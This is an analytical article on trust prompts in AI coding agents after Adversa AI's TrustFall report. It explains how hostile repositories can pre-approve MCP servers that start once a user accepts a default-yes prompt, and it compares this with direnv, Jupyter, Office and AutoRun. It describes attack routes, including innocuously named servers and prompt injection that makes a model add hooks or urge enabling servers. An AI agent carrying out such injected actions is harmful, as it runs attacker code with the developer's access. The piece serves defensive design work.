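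Adversa AI tested the other three agents only after Anthropic had rejected its report on Claude Code. The results led the firm to see the problem as a convention shared by several products rather than a fault in one. It then decided that private reports to individual vendors no longer made sense, reasoning that a convention can't be disclosed to a vendor the way a vulnerability can. That reasoning is somewhat self-serving, since each vendor writes its own prompt and could have changed it.

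| Agent, as tested by May 2026 | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Answer selected in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Yes |

Gemini CLI had the most informative prompt of the four, but the project chooses the server names shown in it. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that a hostile server can have a name as ordinary as "linter". A developer who saw the command behind the name could judge the server better. Folder trust is also off by default in Gemini CLI, so a user who hasn't turned it on may never see the prompt.

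Adversa sells security testing for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. That matters less here because Anthropic, in its reported reply, doesn't dispute what happened. The two companies disagree about whether it should count as a flaw.

Microsoft documents much the same behaviour in VS Code. Once a user trusts a folder, the MCP servers in its workspace configuration can start without a separate trust prompt. Microsoft advises people to open an unfamiliar project in restricted mode and check its tasks, hooks and server commands before trusting it, including any changes other people have made. This advice is good and fairly easy to follow in VS Code, because the user can read those files in the editor while the project is still restricted. It is harder to follow in a terminal agent whose first screen is the trust prompt, because the developer has to leave the prompt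 unanswered, know which files to check, and open them in another program.

### How Claude Code's question changed

Claude Code's trust prompt has had at least three versions. The first read, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-37396 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2025), a copy of the advisory for Check Point's first hook finding, includes that wording. Anthropic made the warning clearer after that finding.

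According to Adversa AI, the second version warned about the project's MCP file and let the user trust everything, trust the folder with its MCP servers off, or refuse. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced it with a shorter prompt: "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The prompt then tells the user that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here". It no longer mentions MCP servers or offers the option to trust the folder with them off.

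The newer wording tells the user that files may execute, which was the main thing missing in 2025, so it is not simply a return to the first. But it describes something Claude Code will be able to do, and a reader could easily take that to mean later, when the agent has a task and perhaps after another question. Donenfeld and Vanunu had misread the original prompt in this way. The word "here" is also misleading, because a server's program can read private keys, cloud credentials and other projects anywhere the developer's account can reach.

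Anthropic has since tightened the rules around the trust prompt. It says that before version 2.1.207, Claude Code accepted server approvals from an untracked local settings file even in a folder the user had never trusted. Claude Code now waits for the trust prompt before accepting them, except in the user's own configuration folders. But its rule against approvals committed to the repository covers only untrusted folders, which implies that these approvals still take effect once the user says yes. The behaviour at the centre of TrustFall therefore appears to remain. Anthropic's description doesn't quote the trust prompt, so it doesn't show whether the wording has changed again.

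### Anthropic's case for the boundary

Anthropic's security team declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to prevent. Anthropic did not answer Help Net Security's request for comment, so the public account of its reasoning comes from Adversa, the other party to the dispute.

According to Adversa AI, Anthropic argues that the trust prompt is the security boundary for all of a project's configuration, including the list of MCP servers and the settings file that approves them. A user who chooses yes has therefore consented to both. Anthropic considers Check Point's 2025 case a vulnerability because the server started before the user answered the prompt, which violated the boundary. In TrustFall the server started after the user answered, so Anthropic considers the boundary to have worked as designed.

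The distinction between before and after is sound, and it matches the working test. Nothing from the project runs in TrustFall until the user has answered, so interactive Claude Code passes. (In a pipeline, where nobody sees the prompt, the argument has nothing to stand on.)

Anthropic's view also has a practical case, close to the one Imms made for VS Code. A developer who trusts a project will often go on to install its dependencies and run its tests, and a malicious author could put the attack there, so a separate question about servers would only delay the attack. This is persuasive for someone about to work on the code, but much less so for someone who wants the agent to explain an unfamiliar repository and doesn't plan to run anything in it. Under the older prompt, that person could have trusted the folder with the servers off.

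The claim that a yes covers the whole configuration is the weakest part, because Anthropic doesn't apply it consistently. Anthropic's settings reference lists several options that Claude Code never accepts from a project, even one the user has trusted. For example, it doesn't accept a project's labels for the menu of models, "so a repository you clone can't relabel the picker". A project also can't change what the user's keys do in the text-entry mode modelled on the editor Vim. These restrictions are sensible, but if trusting a folder doesn't let its author rename a menu item, it is odd that it lets the same author approve a program that runs with full access to the developer's account.

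### Adversa's objection about informed consent

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the trust boundary where it likes, but objects that the person answering the prompt can't tell what the boundary contains. Adversa argues that a reasonable user understands "trust this folder" as trusting the code inside it, and would not expect a program to start at once with access to everything outside the folder. On this view, the developer has given uninformed permission, because the prompt didn't name what would run.

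Adversa most emphasises the comparison with bypassPermissions, the mode in which Claude Code runs everything without asking. In the version Adversa tested, 2.1.129, a project that requested this mode triggered a second warning after the trust prompt, in red and with "No, exit" preselected, but a project that approved its own servers did not. Yet a server's program runs as soon as the server starts, while bypassPermissions has no effect until the model acts. Both can reach whatever the developer's account can reach.

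Anthropic answered that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is defence in depth on one of them, which doesn't mean the other is missing a boundary. The logic is fair, but it doesn't explain why the extra warning went on the setting that is harder to exploit. Anthropic has since protected that setting further by refusing to accept the mode from project files at all.

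Anthropic's history supports Adversa's case more than this comparison does. Its 2025 advisory concerned a prompt that appeared before anything ran, and Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* names the cause in its title. If an unclear question was a vulnerability then, it is hard to see why the question's clarity should fall outside the threat model now. Anthropic's best answer is that the present wording mentions executing files, so the defect is smaller. That is probably true, but it concerns severity, whereas Anthropic's reply, as Adversa reports it, was about scope.

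Adversa proposes that Claude Code refuse server approvals from any settings file inside the project, show a separate prompt for MCP servers with "no" as the default, and ask once about each new server. It also wants to stop projects from pre-approving individual tool calls. Teams commit such approvals to a repository to spare new colleagues the set-up, so Adversa goes too far when it defends its plan by claiming that nobody has a legitimate reason to do so. But the plan would make little extra work for those teams, perhaps one more answer per developer for each server.

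Companies can already impose a version of this. Settings that an administrator deploys centrally override any project's settings, so one policy can turn off self-approval on every machine. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's technology chief, told Help Net Security that the firm hadn't seen companies use the option often, though this is only one vendor's impression. Individual developers who don't know about the setting are also unlikely to have used it.

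### Whether anyone reads the prompt

A clearer trust prompt helps only people who read it. The usual explanation for why people accept security prompts automatically is habituation, the tendency to notice a repeated signal less and less. Adversa AI writes that developers click through generic trust prompts dozens of times a week. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* compares Claude Code's prompt to Chrome's security warnings, which it says almost everyone allows. Neither gives a measurement. Adversa's study tested what four programs did after a yes, but it had no human participants, so it can't show how often people say no.

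Microsoft's 2021 user tests and Jamf's report of real attacks through VS Code are better evidence, but still indirect. Neither measures how often developers approve hostile projects in a coding agent. It would be a mistake to borrow a rate from browser warnings, because those interrupt people in the middle of a different task.

A simpler reason to expect careless answers doesn't depend on fatigue. Suppose one new project in a thousand is hostile. A developer who always presses Enter is right 999 times, and reading the prompt would have changed nothing in any of those cases. By the time the hostile project arrives, the developer has learned to press Enter, and the prompt looks exactly as it did before.

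A default of yes makes this worse, because someone who presses Enter to dismiss the screen without reading it has agreed to it. If the default were no, the same keypress would be a refusal. The developer would be annoyed at having to restart the agent, but nothing would have run.

Anthropic does recognise "prompt fatigue" as a problem for the agent's ordinary approvals, and lists measures against it, such as letting users allow safe commands they run often. Interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a second model reviews many of the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. Users should then see fewer prompts, and may pay more attention to the ones that remain. However, the review doesn't cover a project's server starting up, because the model hasn't proposed that action. The trust prompt therefore matters more when there are fewer approvals elsewhere.

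### One broad question or several narrow ones

VS Code's developers tried separate prompts for each feature before settling on Workspace Trust. A coding agent that asked about each server, hook and helper separately would probably run into the same problem, because a developer faced with eight questions in a row has every reason to accept them all without reading them.

But a broad question hides the differences between projects. The trust prompt uses the same words for a folder of plain source code as for a folder that will start four programs, so the user can't tell from the prompt which one they are approving.

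Claude Code has a stricter rule for commands that the model proposes. According to Anthropic, the agent offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Otherwise, the approval applies only once. When a user gives lasting approval to several commands joined together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs one, up to five rules.

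Folder trust doesn't meet that standard. Claude Code saves it for each folder (except the home folder, where it lasts for one session), and it covers programs not listed in the prompt. Trust in a project's authors is meant to be broader than approval of one command, so some difference is reasonable. But starting a particular program is much more like running a command than judging an author, and the rule Anthropic already uses for commands would fit it well.

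Other agents fall between the two. The trust prompt in Mistral's Vibe lists the project files that would take effect and lets the user trust a subfolder or the whole repository. Mistral warns that the prompt doesn't analyse those files and tells users to review them, especially server definitions and tool permissions. Developers at least learn that there is something to review, but an attacker can rely on many of them not opening the files. In CoCo Desktop, Snowflake separates trust in the workspace from the permission mode and from consent to add a plugin or tool source. Yet trusting the workspace enables the project's own servers, and adding a workspace to the product's agent manager trusts it automatically. This automatic trust is worse than a vague prompt, because a user can grant full trust while doing what looks like routine organising.

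A longer list in the trust prompt may make a developer more confident about saying yes, even if it names a project's servers but omits another way the project can run code. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs reported that both Codex and Claude Code could run a project's code after the user trusted it and before the user's first request, without a model response or a command approval. Its researchers observed that developers tend to look for malicious hooks and skills, which are only two of the many ways a project can run code. *Before the First Prompt* (Vaughan, 2026) concludes that trusting a project is the same as executing its code.

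This is a good reason to distrust partial lists, and it gives Anthropic's broad wording some support, since a general warning is at least never incomplete. But the agent's maker can solve the problem by limiting what a yes authorises. After a yes, the agent should automatically start exactly what the prompt listed, and anything the prompt left out should wait for its own approval. If an unlisted program ran anyway, that would be an ordinary bug, which a researcher could report and the vendor could not dismiss by saying the user had consented.

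The prompt could still be a single question, and one line would be enough for a project without servers or hooks. If a project has them, the same screen could show each command in full and bring back Claude Code's former middle option of trusting the folder with its servers off. Refusal would be the default. Most repositories would never trigger the longer version, so it might be rare enough to still look unusual. If a later update changed the list, the agent would show only the new entries.

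Such a prompt would help a developer who opened a repository to read it, saw that it would start a program, and had no reason to allow that. It would not protect every developer in Adversa's scenario, because a plausible command can be as hard to judge as a plausible name.

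## Consent before execution in direnv, Jupyter, Office and Windows

Other software makers had to decide how much a single approval should cover long before Anthropic and Adversa AI argued about it. Their designs for environment files, notebooks, office documents and USB sticks each attach the user's consent to something different. VS Code's Workspace Trust attaches it to a folder, so it covers whatever the folder contains now or later. Consent can also be attached to particular content, an author or a file's origin. What it is attached to largely determines when it expires.

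| Design | What the user can do before consenting | What consent is attached to | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| direnv | Work in the folder without its environment file | One file's content, at one location | Any change to the file, or a move |
| Jupyter | Read the notebook, without its active output | The user's own work, or a notebook the user has accepted | A change made outside the user's own sessions |
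| Microsoft Office | Read the document, without its macros | The file's origin | A fresh download, which Windows marks again |
| Windows AutoRun, since 2011 | Open a USB stick and look through its files | Place, in the form of the kind of drive | Nothing to end, because the user starts each program by hand |

### direnv: approval of one exact file

direnv gives a developer different environment variables in different folders. Before each new command line, it looks for an environment file in the current folder and the folders above it. The file is a shell script, so loading it means running it. direnv keeps the variables that the script sets and removes them when the developer leaves the folder.

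direnv blocks a new environment file until the developer types a command to allow it. direnv's *unclutter your .profile* explains that otherwise any repository someone pulled, or archive they unpacked, "would be able to wipe your hard drive" as soon as they entered the folder. While the file is blocked, the terminal works normally but without the project's variables. direnv prints a notice but doesn't wait for an answer, so the file stays blocked if the developer ignores it. In the agents that Adversa tested, pressing Enter without reading the prompt counted as consent.

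Graves (2024), in *'shell-authorized-directories' located in the wrong place?*, describes how direnv ties the approval to the content, as part of a proposal to copy the design in the package manager Guix. Let *p* be the file's full path, *c* its content and *H* a function that turns them into a short fingerprint (direnv uses one called SHA-256). When the developer allows the file, direnv stores

*H*(*p*, *c*)

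in the developer's own data folder. It later loads a file only if the file's current path and content produce a fingerprint that is already there. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint, and so does copying the file to another folder. In both cases direnv blocks the file until the developer allows it again. This would have stopped the swapped command in MCPoison.

Saku Laesvuori objected to Graves's proposal because the approved file can load other files, which the fingerprint doesn't cover. In Laesvuori's own projects, the file that Guix would approve only loads a second file containing the real definitions, so an attacker could change the second file without invalidating the approval. If Laesvuori were the attacker, he would rearrange a repository this way before adding anything malicious. Fingerprinting the whole folder might work, but Laesvuori wasn't sure it would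 be fast enough in large projects.

Graves replied that the user would at least have explicitly agreed to run a file that depends on others. This helps if a self-contained file starts loading something new after it was approved, because the change needs fresh approval. It doesn't help with a project arranged as Laesvuori described. Graves later accepted that the first message had overstated a marginal improvement, and warned against "a false promise that could make people less careful". As one alternative, Graves suggested loading the file automatically only if Guix could build the environment in a container without network access.

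direnv has since narrowed the gap. From version 2.38.0, the environment file can list further files, and a change to any of them cancels the approval. For pixi, a package manager whose project files can define start-up scripts, direnv adds the manifest and lock file to the list itself. This works well for a team worried about later changes, but the author of the environment file otherwise decides what goes on the list, and a hostile author would leave out the file that mattered. Direct loading of another environment file still bypasses the check.

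A coding agent could build such a list without relying on the project's author, because it can read the names of any repository scripts from the hooks' commands.

Approving every change is tiresome for people who edit these files often, and since February 2018 direnv has let users trust whole folders regardless of their contents. direnv warns that anyone who can write to a trusted folder, including collaborators on a repository, can then run any code on the user's computer.

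Guix already kept a list of approved folders in the user's settings. Nieuwenhuizen (2023) found, while looking for an equivalent of direnv's option, that a malformed line in this list made Guix approve every folder on the computer. Guix warned about the line but then treated the warning as a match. Nieuwenhuizen sent a fix that made it continue checking the rest of the list. A damaged or unreadable entry in an agent's record of approvals should likewise count as no approval.

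Guix also does better than some coding agents when no one is there to give consent. When it runs without an interactive terminal, it ignores the project's environment files, whereas Claude Code's ordinary headless mode runs a project's hooks even in a folder that nobody has trusted.

### Jupyter: output the user produced

A Jupyter notebook stores results next to the code that produced them, so a reader can look at a colleague's chart without running the analysis again. Some results are small web pages, and any JavaScript in them would run when the notebook displayed them. IPython, the project Jupyter grew out of, aimed to ensure that no code runs just because someone has opened a notebook they didn't write. This aim is close to the working test for agents, but it covers only a single document.

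In an untrusted notebook, Jupyter removes potentially active content from HTML and never runs JavaScript. The reader can still see the code, explanatory text and ordinary results such as printed numbers and still images, but interactive charts may be missing or unresponsive. Most people who only want to read a notebook would hardly notice the difference. The loss is smaller than in VS Code's restricted mode, where many extensions stop working.

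Jupyter bases trust on one question, "Did the current user do this?" Output that the user has just produced by running the code is trusted immediately, without a prompt. To remember this after the notebook closes, Jupyter computes a signature when the user saves it. If *n* is the notebook's content and *k* is a secret key belonging to the user, the signature is

*s* = *F*(*k*, *n*)

where *F* is a function whose result nobody can work out without the key. Jupyter stores *s* in a database that only the user's account can write to. The next time someone opens the notebook on that account, Jupyter computes the signature again and trusts the stored output if it finds a match. If a colleague has edited the file in the meantime, there is no match and the active output stays off.

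direnv manages without a secret key because the project can't write to the folder that holds the approvals. IPython's earlier design kept the signature inside the notebook file, where a stranger could alter it, and the key was what made this safe. A stranger could copy an old signature, but it would match only the content the user had already signed. An approval can therefore travel with a project as long as the project's author couldn't have produced it. Claude Code's early server approvals had no such protection, since anyone who could edit the settings file could write one.

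Jupyter treats a notebook as untrusted at first, even from an honest colleague, because the current user didn't run it. The user can accept it as is, through a menu or a command, or rerun it to replace the old output. If the user runs only some of it and leaves untrusted output in place, the trust lasts only for that session. HTML and JavaScript in the explanatory text are never trusted, even in a notebook the user has accepted. Anthropic similarly refused certain project settings regardless of the user's answer.

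The weak point is that a reader may run a whole notebook just to get one chart back. The code then has all the access of the notebook's computing process, which on a developer's own machine is usually the same as the developer's. Jupyter allows this, on the documented principle that code a user decides to run may do anything. A signature records that the user ran a notebook, which is not evidence that running it was wise.

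For a coding agent, the useful part is recognising the user's own work. If a developer adds a hook through the agent's settings screen, the agent could sign the entry and run it in later sessions without asking, but stop running it if a pulled change altered it. Developers would see fewer questions about projects they had configured themselves, which should make the remaining questions easier to notice.

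But Jupyter's question is harder to answer when a model can edit files. If a prompt injection led the model to add a hook, the agent's own program would have written the hook without the user choosing it. The agent should therefore sign only what the user has entered or confirmed directly. It also has to protect the key from the programs it starts, which run under the user's account and could otherwise sign anything.

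### Office: where the file came from

Macros are small programs stored inside Office documents. They often automate repetitive spreadsheet work, but they can also download and start other software. Since Office 2010, Word, Excel and PowerPoint have opened files from the internet in Protected View, a read-only mode in which macros don't run, so people can read a document without first deciding whether to trust its author.

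Microsoft explains that Windows adds an attribute called the Mark of the Web to files from an untrusted location. The mark records a security zone, such as the internet or a list of trusted sites. A browser or mail program normally has the mark added when it saves a file, so the sender doesn't choose the zone. Office can then use the mark to apply different rules to a stranger's spreadsheet and one the user made.

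Before 2022, a reader could run the macros in a downloaded Office document with two clicks. The first, on "Enable Editing", closed Protected View, and the second, on "Enable Content", let the macros run with the reader's own access. Office asked for consent before the macros ran, but attackers could use the document itself to influence the answer. They often filled the visible page with a picture telling the reader that the document was protected and that they had to click both buttons to see it.

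Companies could already use a policy to block macros in downloaded files, but Sophos' *At last office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* notes that it was off by default. Microsoft's *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S* describes a similar block that Microsoft had turned on for subscribers using Office on that locked-down edition of Windows. The 2022 change brought the block to ordinary Office users on Windows.

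Under the new default, Office no longer shows the button that enabled macros in files marked as coming from the internet. Office Watch's *How Mark of the Web stops bad document infections* describes a red bar in its place. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the bar has a button that leads to an article about the danger. Someone who still wants the macros has to save the file and remove the mark, usually through the file's properties in Windows, so enabling them now takes deliberate steps outside the document's window.

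The change began to reach users on 12 April 2022. In July, Wolfe's *Microsoft Backtracks (Temporarily?) on Policy to Block All Macros* (2022) reported that Microsoft was reversing it and had confirmed this only in the comments under a blog post. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* gives 27 July as the date the block would return. Some disruption was unavoidable because many businesses depend on macros in files they receive.

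Microsoft lets administrators make exceptions by origin, for example by adding the company's own file-sharing addresses to the trusted sites. Windows may still mark a file from those addresses, but Microsoft says that Office applies the ordinary macro settings to it instead of the default block. Trusting a whole sharing service also means trusting any file uploaded by an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.

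Attackers could still get around the block. They could send a document inside a disk image. Windows put the mark on the image but not on the files inside it, so the document looked like a local one. Microsoft changed Windows in November 2022 so that files in a disk image inherit the mark. Attackers could also use a shortcut file, which could start a program without a macro.

Origin would be harder for a coding agent to use. Git doesn't add the Mark of the Web to repositories it clones, and other operating systems record downloads differently or not at all. An agent might look up the repository's address in Git's configuration, but when a folder arrives as an archive, whoever packed it can write any address there. The program that fetched the files therefore has to record their origin, and a missing record should never count as a sign of safety. Office treated unmarked files as local, which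 is why the disk images worked.

Office's separation of reading, editing and running would be easier to apply to a coding agent. A person can leave Protected View to correct a spreadsheet while its macros stay blocked. A coding agent could let someone accept a project for reading and editing while the project's hooks and tool servers stayed off. Claude Code's older prompt similarly let users trust a folder without its MCP servers. The control for turning on hooks and tool servers should be kept outside anything the project's files can change, including the model's replies, because a hostile instruction file could make the model recommend turning them on.

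### AutoRun: no automatic start from a USB stick

AutoRun let the maker of a disc or drive include a small settings file that named a program for Windows to offer or start when someone inserted the disc or drive. This was convenient for software sold on CDs, because the installer appeared when the buyer put in the disc. It also helped worms spread, because an infected computer could write the same settings file and a copy of the worm to every USB stick plugged into it.

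Windows XP could start a program from a CD without asking. For a USB stick, it generally showed a menu of actions first, but a settings file on the stick could add an entry to that menu and choose its label and icon. The Conficker worm made its entry look like the standard option for opening the folder to view files, so people who chose it started the worm instead. The MCP server called "linter" in the discussion of TrustFall would exploit the same weakness, since the user relies on a description that a stranger wrote.

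Windows 7 stopped offering these entries for USB sticks but kept them for CDs and DVDs. In 2009 Microsoft released an update with the same restriction for XP and Vista, but users had to download it themselves until Microsoft began distributing it through Windows Update on 8 February 2011. The change added no new prompt, and users lost only a convenience, since they could still open a stick and start any program on it by hand.

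The AutoRun restriction depended on Windows identifying the drive correctly. Some USB sticks had hardware that made part of the stick appear to be a CD, so programs there could still use AutoRun. Claude Code's worktree flaw was similar because a file in the project could determine which trusted folder the agent looked up. Rules based on a file's location work only if an untrusted party can't control how the computer identifies that location.

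For coding agents, AutoRun is the best precedent for removing an automatic start, as Cursor could do with tasks that run when a folder opens. Microsoft's experience also favours changing the default over offering an option. The optional update had been available for about a year and a half when Microsoft began sending it to everyone, and the people most likely to pick up an infected USB stick had probably not looked for the update.
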